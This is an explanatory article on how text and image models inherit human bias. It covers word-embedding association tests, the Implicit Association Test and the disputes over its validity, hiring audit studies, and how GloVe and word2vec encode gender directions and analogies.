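# Bias that text and image models inherit from human data, and the evidence from association tests, advertising and pricing

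## What does it mean for a model to inherit human bias?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns rules from examples. When the examples are people's writing, photographs or decisions, the rules reflect how those people thought and how unequal their world was. Researchers call this inherited bias. It can appear in translation software that refers to every doctor as a man, in image generators, in chatbots, and in tools that rank job applicants or set prices. "Bias" has several meanings, and people often mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

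### How a program learns from examples

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications and supplies the files of ten thousand past applicants, each with a label recording whether the firm hired that person. These examples are the training data, and the program learns to predict the label from the rest of the file. A program that sorts cases into categories, such as "invite" or "reject", is called a classifier. During training, it adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels as often as possible. Nobody tells it which details matter, so if the firm usually hired people with a typing certificate, the classifier gives weight to typing certificates, whether or not the job involves typing.

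Programs that learn from ordinary text don't need such notes, because they can learn from which words appear near each other. They learn an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that represents it (around 300 in the systems of the mid-2010s). Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are. Treat each list as an arrow, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

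cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers per word, and "rose" is (4, 3), "joy" is (3, 4) and "mosquito" is (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The cosine similarity of "rose" and "joy" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so their vectors point in almost the same direction. The cosine similarity of "mosquito" and "joy" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the embedding represents them as unrelated.

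Most words have more than one meaning, which makes comparisons between single words noisy. Researchers therefore compare sets of words and report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores (a measure of their spread). If one class averages 60 on an exam and another averages 55, with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

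*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) applied this measure to a word embedding built from web text. Names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than names of insects were, with a d of 1.50. In an earlier experiment that timed 32 people as they sorted the same kinds of words, d was 1.35. The first figure is based on differences among words and the second on people's reaction times, and Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

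### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one that sometimes reads high and sometimes low is only imprecise. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written as guidance for the US standards agency NIST, points out that such error can occur without prejudice or bad intent. Machine-learning researchers also use the word more loosely, for any prior information that influences a program's guesses, whether or not it leads to error. A program needs such information to guess the next word of a sentence. The link between flowers and pleasantness is a harmless example of bias in this loose sense, and it reflects how people write about flowers.

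Social psychologists use "bias" to mean a stereotyped association between a group of people and a trait, such as "nurses are women". That association also reflects a statistical regularity, because most nurses are women. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's name was associated with female words and the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. An association can therefore be accurate on average but wrong about individuals, such as male nurses. An earlier draft of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), includes an example from Google Translate. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and the software of the time guessed each person's sex when it translated a pair of Turkish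 sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

Bias in the sense of unfair treatment requires a decision that leaves somebody worse off. In a 2004 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the applicants' names. Human employers were 50% more likely to offer interviews to applicants with names common among white Americans than to applicants with names common among Black Americans. When Caliskan and colleagues looked up the same names in their embedding, the white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words. This stereotyped association matches the direction of the employers' behaviour, but the embedding made no decisions about applicants. It could contribute to unfair treatment if a firm built it into a screening tool, though whether it would change who gets an interview would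 need to be tested.

The law deals mainly with treatment, and it forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, called protected traits. For employment in the United States, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) listed race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. An employer can break the law by treating someone worse because of such a trait. A rule that never mentions the trait can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification.

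A regularity in a model is not necessarily an injustice, and the same association can be harmful in one use and necessary in another. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of gender stereotypes about occupations. These would do damage in a program that judges applicants, but a program that reads old job advertisements to find out whether men or women did the work needs them. The researchers conclude that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought", and they doubt that removing associations from embeddings is wise. They argue that prejudice can be recognised only by its consequences, so no formula can identify it from inside the model.

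Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, agree that many biases are harmless but are more willing to condemn an association before anyone has acted on it. They define bias as a departure from some standard of symmetry, as when a coin favours heads. They would accept a language model linking "prostate" more strongly to "male" than to "female", because that asymmetry is correct. If the model links "doctor" more strongly to "male", they call the bias unacceptable and recommend measures such as retraining.

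The disagreement is partly about who controls how a model is used. A firm that builds a model for one purpose can check how the association affects its decisions and correct them. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, which is a reason to remove the association before the model is used, but doing so discards facts that some users need. Prejudice can also return through other variables that were left in place.

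### Three routes from people to models

Models learn associations from the text and pictures they are trained on. Some associations are harmless, such as "peanut butter" with "jelly", while others reflect social stereotypes. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reviews findings that female terms occur more often near words about nursing and male terms near words about doctors, and that many such patterns also appear in children's books and television. The paper treats both kinds of pairing as the same sort of fact about language. A learning program does too, because word counts don't distinguish stereotypes from other pairings. Image models can learn associations in a similar way, from which people appear in which settings and from the captions beside them. Bias can arise even when the data are accurate. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term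 "historical bias" for cases where the world as it is does not match the values a model ought to serve.

When a model's training labels record past human decisions, the model learns the bias in those decisions. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explained this to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a classifier trained on its files will learn to reject them too. If managers gave disabled employees lower ratings than others for equally good work, the program will predict that disabled applicants will perform worse. It treats the labels as correct and has nothing to check them against. Researchers call this label bias. It can make a model look accurate, because accuracy is usually measured against the same skewed labels.

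The last way a model can inherit bias is through its input variables. A classifier that isn't given an applicant's race may still be given a postcode, which is a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would soon leave. One of its best predictors was the distance between a worker's home and workplace. Evolv knew that distance could track race and stopped using it, but other companies did not. This kind of bias can arise even when the records are accurate and no manager is prejudiced. Distance does help to predict who will leave, but using it also passes the effects of housing segregation on to job applicants.

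One product can combine all of these. A résumé screener might start from a language model, learn from a firm's past hiring decisions and read each applicant's address.

### Gaps between groups that have other causes

A model can produce worse outcomes for one group because its training data contain too few examples of that group, so a difference in outcomes does not by itself show that the model has inherited anyone's prejudice. Suppose a program recognises all 95 faces from one group in a test set but none of the five from another. Its overall accuracy is 95%, yet it is useless to the second group. Barocas and Selbst make a similar point about age: if the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones, the program will mostly learn to favour the younger workers' credentials. Collecting more examples of the group can fix this kind of fault, but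 if the labels are prejudiced, adding more of them will only strengthen the prejudice in the model. The two problems overlap, since a firm may have few records of a group because it refused to hire its members.

A score can also be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag a larger share of reliable people in one of them. For example, a credit score might sort two groups of 100 borrowers into "high risk" and "low risk". In both groups, half of the high-risk borrowers default, as do 5% of the low-risk borrowers. Group A has 20 high-risk borrowers and group B has 60. Among the people who would repay, the score wrongly flags 10 out of 86 in group A (12%) and 30 out of 68 in group B (44%), so reliable borrowers in group B are far more likely to lose a loan. The gap arises because default is more common in group B (32% against 14%), and past discrimination may be part of the reason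 for that difference.

Markets also produce gaps in who sees an advert, even when the system's data contains no stereotypes. If many advertisers compete for the attention of young women, reaching them costs more, so a system that buys the cheapest views will show a job advert mostly to men.

A model may also form biases after training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that language models can develop new social biases through the choices they try out. Even a model trained on cleaned data could get a good result from the first group it tries, stop trying the others, and never discover that they would have done as well.

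### Explicit and implicit bias

Explicit bias is an attitude or stereotype that a person or model states when asked directly. Implicit bias is an association between a group and a trait that shows up in indirect tests. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task in which researchers infer associations from how fast people pair categories. Psychologists drew the distinction because many people endorse equality in a questionnaire but still show stereotypical associations in a timed test.

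Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a comparable split in language models that had been through alignment training, the later stage of training that steers a model towards helpful and inoffensive answers. They tested GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, in the spring of 2024. It overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when the researchers had it write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management, it tended to give weddings to Julia and management to Ben.

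For a model, "implicit" describes the kind of test that produced the result. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge a sexist sentence in one prompt and to divide work in another, and the stereotype appeared in only one set of answers. This does not show that GPT-4 held an opinion about women and concealed it. The researchers say they borrowed methods from psychology without meaning to anthropomorphise the models, and they measured only observable output. When applied to people, "implicit" usually also means that the test detects automatic associations that a person controls poorly and may not be aware of.

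## What does the Implicit Association Test measure in people?

The IAT rests on the assumption that people sort things faster when categories that go together in their minds share a response. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the test in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998), and more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have since reported research with it. Psychologists still disagree about whether a score reflects a hidden attitude, the person's situation at the time, or mostly an attitude they would state if asked.

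### How reaction times become a score

The race version of the test shows the first names (or faces) of Black and white people, mixed with words such as "lucky" and "grief". They appear one at a time, and the participant presses a left or right key to sort each into its category. The 1998 experiments had five steps. The later standard version splits each combined task into a practice block and a longer test block, which makes seven:

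| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White names | Black names |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | White names and pleasant words | Black names and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | White names and pleasant words | Black names and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | Black names | White names |
| 6 | 20 | Black names and pleasant words | White names and unpleasant words |
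| 7 | 40 | Black names and pleasant words | White names and unpleasant words |

The trial numbers follow Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*. Participants sort names and words without giving an opinion about anyone. In the combined blocks, names and words alternate, so participants keep switching between two sorting rules. Half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look a little stronger.

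The standard score, D, is the difference between a participant's average times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that participant's times. Suppose Maria averages 780 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, and all her times in those two blocks have a standard deviation of 300. In blocks 4 and 7 she averages 700 and 820, with a standard deviation of 240.

Practice blocks: (900 − 780) / 300 = 0.40

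Test blocks: (820 − 700) / 240 = 0.50

D = (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45

Maria was faster when white names shared a key with pleasant words, so her score is positive. Scores run from −2 to 2, and *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) treats scores between −0.15 and 0.15 as little or no bias. By that standard, Maria associates "good" more with white people than with Black people.

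Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the larger raw gaps that slow responders produce. If Maria's grandfather took exactly twice as long as she did on every item, his gaps would be 240 milliseconds instead of 120, but his standard deviations would also double, so his D would still be 0.45. The scoring rules also add a time penalty for errors and exclude anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since such people are pressing keys without trying to be accurate.

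### The first results

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz began with categories that nearly everyone feels the same way about. The effect size of 1.35 for flowers and insects comes from this experiment, in which students were on average 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. A second experiment compared Korean American and Japanese American students, who might be expected to differ. Each group tended to be faster when its own surnames shared a key with pleasant words, and the difference was larger among students with closer ties to their group's language and community.

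In the third experiment, which made the test famous, 26 white students sorted names common among white and Black Americans. They were faster when the white names shared a key with pleasant words. The effect size was 1.30 for men's names and 1.03 for women's, or about 1.17 on average. On a questionnaire, 19 of the students had rated Black people at least as favourably as white people, but 18 of those 19 had an IAT score favouring white people. Researchers later used the test's word lists to look for the same associations in word embeddings.

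Greenwald and colleagues saw signs of unconscious prejudice in this result, but they noted that familiarity might also explain it. White students might know fewer people called Latisha than Betsy, and people tend to like what is familiar. Later experiments weakened this explanation. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) write in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* that the names need not be very familiar as long as participants can easily tell which category each name belongs to.

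The gap between questionnaires and IAT scores persisted in much larger samples. Morehouse and Banaji analysed 3.3 million American tests taken on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. On the IAT, 65% of respondents showed a pro-white association, while only 29% said they preferred white people. Visitors to the site chose to take part, so these percentages do not describe Americans in general. The 65% also depends on which score is taken to mean "no preference". Hart Blanton and colleagues argue that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation above zero, and that the usual scoring therefore overstates how many people favour white people by about 30%. Dario Cvencek and colleagues defended zero as the neutral point with data from 36 studies and 9,808 people. They used a theory of how a person's associations fit together, which predicts a particular pattern only if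 a score of zero means no difference. The data closely matched that pattern, but this supports zero only if one accepts the theory.

### How far to trust one person's score

A single score is a poor guide to an individual. In their review, Greenwald and colleagues report an average internal consistency of 0.80, which means that different parts of one sitting agree well with each other. But when people retake the test on another occasion, their two scores have an average correlation of only 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies that a third of the people who score above average the first time will score below average the second time.

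The inventor of the test and his 21 co-authors accept the consequence. They write that a retest correlation of 0.50 is good enough for comparing groups but does not justify treating one result as a diagnosis of one person's attitude. They compare the IAT to blood pressure, which researchers measure several times before drawing conclusions about a patient. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k tests when a single test has reliability r:

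reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With eight tests and r = 0.50, this comes to 0.89. The average of eight IATs had the same reliability in one dataset that followed people over two years. Repeating the test can therefore remove most of the random noise, but it cannot show that the stable part of the score is an attitude, because a habit of handling the task in a certain way would also affect the score every time.

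### Do scores predict what people do?

Estimates of the correlation between IAT scores and behaviour have fallen as reviews have pooled more studies and narrowed to behaviour towards social groups. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues combined 122 research reports covering 14,900 people in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), the third paper in the series that introduced the D score. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physical reactions was 0.274, which means that IAT scores accounted for about 7.5% of the variation in those outcomes (the square of the correlation). Questionnaires had a higher average correlation, 0.361, but the IAT was the better predictor in the 32 samples that dealt with behaviour between Black and white people.

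Four years later, *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.15. It concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) gathered 217 reports covering 36,071 people and found that the IAT added a small amount to what questionnaires predicted about behaviour towards social groups. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) estimates this addition at about 2% of the variation, even for a hypothetical IAT free of random error.

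The mix of topics explains part of the disagreement. The 2009 review included subjects such as voting and shopping, where people have little reason to hide their views. On the Project Implicit site's predecessor, IAT scores correlated at 0.69 with stated preferences between the 2000 presidential candidates, but at only 0.29 with stated racial preferences. The 2009 review found that IAT scores and stated preferences both predict behaviour better when they agree, so a review with more political studies will have a higher average.

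The reviewers also made different choices about which results to count. Greenwald and his co-authors later objected that Oswald's team had included outcomes the IAT had no theoretical reason to predict. Kurdi and colleagues found that study design made a large difference. Studies with the best match between test and behaviour averaged 0.37, while those with the worst averaged 0.02. The higher figure comes from only 13 samples, so it is an estimate of how well the test can predict behaviour under favourable conditions.

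Small studies may have inflated all these averages. Schimmack points to a brain-imaging study of 12 people that reported a correlation of 0.58 between race IAT scores and activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses. With 12 people, a correlation has to be about that large to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, published small studies will report large correlations even when the true correlation is small.

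*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) tested how well each measure predicted 250 outcomes, using more than 100,000 participants. The single-category IAT, which asks about one group at a time, predicted those outcomes better than the standard IAT.

### A joint study by supporters and critics

The most direct attempt to settle the question is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, tested 2,114 white Americans. The team of 13 included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the critical 2013 review. Participants completed four indirect tests, four questionnaires about race and four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination, such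 as deciding how far to trust a partner with money. The indirect tests included the standard IAT and the single-category IAT. The other two were an evaluative priming task, which measures how seeing a face affects the speed of judging a word, and the affect misattribution procedure, which measures how seeing a face affects someone's opinion of an unrelated symbol.

The researchers used structural equation modelling, which treats several imperfect measures as signs of one underlying variable and estimates how the underlying variables are related after removing random error. The questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained about 2.5% beyond that. There was some evidence that the indirect tests predicted discrimination better among people with weaker mental control and less motivation to avoid prejudice, as one would expect if automatic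 reactions influence people who don't or can't correct them.

These percentages describe the estimated underlying variables, and actual IAT scores predicted much less. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, points out that the standard race IAT correlated with the four tasks at 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. The tasks were unreliable, which limits how well any test could predict them.

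The collaborators disagreed about what the result means. On the optimistic reading, a large study designed partly by sceptics confirmed that indirect tests pick up something related to discrimination that questionnaires miss. Even a small bias could matter if it influenced thousands of decisions by recruiters or police officers. On the pessimistic reading, asking people directly worked far better, and a few laboratory games are weak evidence about hiring or policing. All the collaborators agreed that the next step should be studying organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

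Two critics reanalysed the data after a preprint appeared in 2025, and both questioned whether even the 2.5% was real. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the two IATs are nearly the same task, so their results may agree because the same people are good at that kind of sorting. The published model included no such link between the two tests, and it put the correlation between the implicit and explicit variables at 0.41. When Schimmack assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid, the correlation rose to about 0.74, with a plausible range of 0.56 to 0.92. Even in this model, the two variables overlap heavily but are not identical, because the range stays below 1.

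Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, simulated 1,000 people with one underlying attitude that influenced their behaviour, and gave each person two noisy measures of it. By construction, neither measure contained any information beyond the attitude. Yet when both were used together to predict behaviour, both were statistically significant, because each helped to correct the other's errors. An IAT could similarly appear to add something to a questionnaire even if both measured the same attitude.

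Feraco then added a general racial attitude to the model of the real data, and the separate contribution of the indirect tests was no longer significant. This result is less convincing than the simulation because his published code uses only six variances and covariances to estimate eight unknown quantities describing how the underlying variables relate. Other sets of values would therefore fit the data equally well. His simulation shows that the 2.5% could be an artefact, but the reanalysis does not establish that it is.

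### Attitude, situation or place?

The original interpretation was that the IAT detects a lasting attitude that people cannot observe in themselves. The claims that the attitude is hidden and that it lasts rest on different evidence.

The case for a hidden attitude rests mainly on the weak correlation between IAT scores and questionnaires, which is about 0.30 for race. A weak correlation would also appear if both measured the same attitude but one measured it badly. Morehouse and Banaji reply that the correlation rises only to 0.47 in a model that allows for measurement error, and that two related attitudes fit the data better than one. Schimmack answers that such models remove random error but not effects specific to the IAT as a task. He compares the IAT with evaluative priming, which is supposed to detect the same hidden attitude. If both did, they should correlate more strongly with each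 other than either does with a questionnaire. In the data he cites, the race IAT correlated at 0.24 with priming and at 0.31 with self-reports.

Adam Hahn and colleagues tested awareness more directly by asking people to predict their own IAT results. The predictions were quite accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures attitudes people cannot detect. Many defenders have since adopted a more modest definition. Greenwald and colleagues recommend using "implicit" to mean that a test measures something indirectly, without implying that it is unconscious. This definition avoids the objection but gives up the claim that the test reveals unconscious bias, which first drew public attention to it. Other defenders told Schimmack that a large overlap between the IAT and questionnaires fit how many researchers already thought about attitudes. He asked why anyone should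 then use the IAT, when questionnaires are cheaper.

If IAT scores mainly reflected the situation, a person's scores should become less alike as time passes and circumstances change. Schimmack, a critic of the test, cites a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. Correlations between any two rounds of race IAT scores were between 0.37 and 0.40, and the longest gap did not produce the lowest correlation. Greenwald, the test's inventor, and his co-authors also report that retest correlations are similar over short and long intervals. Schimmack and Greenwald agree that each score contains a lasting component and a lot of noise.

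Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) investigated which part of the response is unstable. They analysed race IATs that 2,036 people had taken twice, using statistical models that separate the influence of an association from the ability to identify the correct key. The ability was fairly stable from one occasion to the next, but the associations were not. The researchers could not tell whether the associations had changed or the test had measured them poorly.

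Keith Payne and his colleagues propose using the test to study places instead of people. In their "bias of crowds" model, people's surroundings bring certain associations to mind, and averaging many people's scores shows how strongly a place has this effect. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) describes data from 18 college campuses. Individual students' scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.25, but the campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the team shuffled students into random groups, the higher correlation disappeared, so averaging alone had not produced it. Average scores across US counties are also higher where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860, and those counties have more segregation and wider racial gaps in poverty today.

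Paul Connor and Ellen Evers offered a simpler account, in which individuals have attitudes, the IAT measures them with a lot of error, and averaging cancels the error. More biased people may just live near each other. They argued that a stable average proves little, because average scores also differed reliably by day of the week and were highest on Sundays. Payne and colleagues replied that they had never denied differences between individuals, and that we can learn about a school from its average exam score even though individual pupils sit the exams. Much of this dispute is about what to call the same statistical fact. The campus and county averages contain information that single scores lack, but they can't show whether a place makes people biased or biased people have gathered there.

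### Discrimination measured without the test

In *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, Fuller takes a favourable view of the meta-analyses and concludes that the link between implicit bias and biased behaviour is large enough to matter. He adds that this does not establish that the bias causes the behaviour. A different kind of experiment can show, without measuring anyone's attitudes, that race affects decisions.

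In an audit study, researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a sign of group membership. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé experiment, the best-known example, found callback rates of about 9.7% for typically white names and 6.5% for typically Black names, so the rate for white names was about 50% higher. A stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names considerably more than those with Black-sounding names.

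Later research has confirmed the direction of the effect. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) pooled 24 American field experiments conducted since 1989. White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and the gap had not narrowed over 25 years.

The largest experiment found a smaller average gap. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. Some companies showed almost no gap, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

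Audit studies also have limits. A first name can suggest social class as well as race, and a callback doesn't always lead to a job. Nor can the studies show why a recruiter passed over an application. The recruiter might consciously dislike Black applicants, make guesses about them from group averages, or react to an association without noticing it. Still, the evidence of discrimination in hiring would hold even if the IAT measured nothing beyond what people say about themselves.

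## How do word embeddings learn human associations?

Researchers use the IAT to infer associations from how quickly people sort words, and word embeddings to look for similar associations in what people write. Two programs made word embeddings popular: word2vec, which a team at Google released in 2013, and GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford University released in 2014. Both represent each word as a vector based only on which words occur near it, so a stereotype that influences which words people write together also influences the vectors.

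Word2vec and GloVe give every word one fixed vector. Today's language models compute a new vector each time a word appears, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Fixed embeddings are easier to study, and researchers still maintain them. In *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025), Riley Carlson, John Bauer and Christopher Manning retrained GloVe on 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and news text, about twice the amount used for the 2014 version.

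### From word counts to vectors

GloVe starts by counting. The program moves a window of, say, ten words through the text and records which words appear in it together. Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning, because "the" occurs near "nurse" far more often than "hospital" does. A better measure compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

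Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word on its own. The logarithm of M is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive for words that occur together more often than they would by chance and negative for words that do so less often.

Suppose a text yields a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Nurse" is the first word in 1,000 of them, and "she" is the second word in 10,000. By chance, "nurse" and "she" would share 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 pairs. If they actually share 40, M is 4 and the PMI is log 4 = 1.39. If "he" is just as common as "she" but shares only 5 pairs with "nurse", M is 0.5 and the PMI is −0.69.

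The largest of the original GloVe embeddings covers 2.2 million different words. A table with a cell for every pair of words would have almost 5 trillion cells, most of them empty. GloVe replaces the table with a vector of 300 numbers for each word. It starts with random vectors and adjusts them until the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of how often the words occur together.

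A vector of three hundred numbers is too small to store a separate fact about every pair of words, so words with similar neighbours must have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "midwife" both occur near "ward", "patient" and "she", so their vectors end up close together even if the two words rarely appear in the same sentence.

Word2vec learns by prediction. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe a version that learns to predict the neighbours of each word. In "The nurse finished her shift", the program might take "nurse" as the central word and "her" as a neighbour. Every word has two vectors, one (v) for when it is the central word and one (u) for when it is a neighbour. Comparing "her" with every other word in the vocabulary would take too long, so the program learns to tell real neighbours from a few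 words drawn at random. For this pair, it adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(u_her · v_nurse) + Σ log σ(−u_random · v_nurse)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and the sum runs over the random words. A dot product of 0 for "her" and "nurse" gives a 50% probability that they are real neighbours, and a dot product of 2 gives 88%. Each time "her" appears near "nurse", training raises their dot product and lowers the dot product of "nurse" and a random word such as "gravel". After billions of these small steps, words that appear near similar words have similar vectors.

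The two programs look different but produce much the same result. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg connected word2vec's vectors to a compressed table of PMI values, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts.

### How a stereotype becomes a direction

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction. To see what it contains, suppose that dot products match PMI exactly. Then for any word w,

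(woman − man) · w = PMI(woman, w) − PMI(man, w) = log [P(w | woman) / P(w | man)]

where P(w | woman) is the probability of finding w near "woman". If "homemaker" is four times as likely to occur near "woman" as near "man", the result is log 4 = 1.39. If "captain" is half as likely, it is −0.69. How far a word lies along this direction therefore depends on how unevenly writers use it around the two sexes, whatever their reasons.

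The same arithmetic lets embeddings solve analogies. The words that appear near "king" differ from those near "queen" in much the same way as the words near "man" differ from those near "woman". If the ratios were identical for every neighbouring word, king − queen would equal man − woman, so king − man + woman would equal queen. Mikolov and colleagues found the same pattern in geography, where Madrid − Spain + France is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

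Counting phrases can give the wrong idea of which gender people associate with a job. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Anyone who counted only those two phrases would conclude that nursing is a male job. But the vector for "nurse" reflects all the words that occur around "nurse", and it lies closer to the vectors for female words.

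*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why this works. It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term per attribute, so switching a word from masculine to feminine always adds the same vector. The theory ignores complications such as words with several meanings, but it explains why, in experiments, the gender direction survives even when researchers delete every direct pairing of words such as "king" and "queen".

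Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. Only 256 cells (0.4%) pair words that differ in gender alone. The other cells still contain information about gender, because "king" and "queen" also differ in how often they occur near other words. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the matching pairs from a table based on Wikipedia, and the resulting embeddings solved analogies almost as well as before. They did not test stereotypes, but the result suggests that deleting a few openly sexist sentences from the training text would leave most of an association in place.

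### The gender direction and the programmer analogy

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news articles. A single pair such as "man" and "woman" gives an unreliable gender direction, partly because "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb, so they used ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the results varied most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction.

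The researchers also placed occupations on a scale from "she" to "he". The occupations nearest "she" included homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, while those nearest "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain. American crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with its position on the scale. A GloVe embedding built from web pages put the occupations in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern wasn't limited to one program or to news writing.

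Across 327 occupations, the average association with the gender direction was modest. The cosine similarity, ignoring sign, averaged 0.08, while random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The occupations at each end of the gender direction are better evidence than this average.

Gender can also affect the distance between two words whose definitions have nothing to do with gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender.

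The study became famous for its analogies. When the researchers asked for the word that relates to "woman" as "computer programmer" relates to "man", the program returned "homemaker". They also had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differed in the same way as "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers judged each pair. At least half rated the pair as appropriate in 72 cases, such as "queen" and "king", and as stereotyped in 29, such as "sewing" and "carpentry".

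Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, objected that the usual search could not have returned "computer programmer". The program calculates computer programmer − man + woman and finds the nearest word, but it skips the three words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues had mentioned this rule in passing, and Bolukbasi and colleagues described it in an appendix. The rule makes sense for capitals, where the right answer is always a new word. It makes less sense for occupations, where the unbiased answer may be the same word again. Nissim and colleagues lifted the restriction and got different answers from the same embedding:

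| Question | Usual search | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

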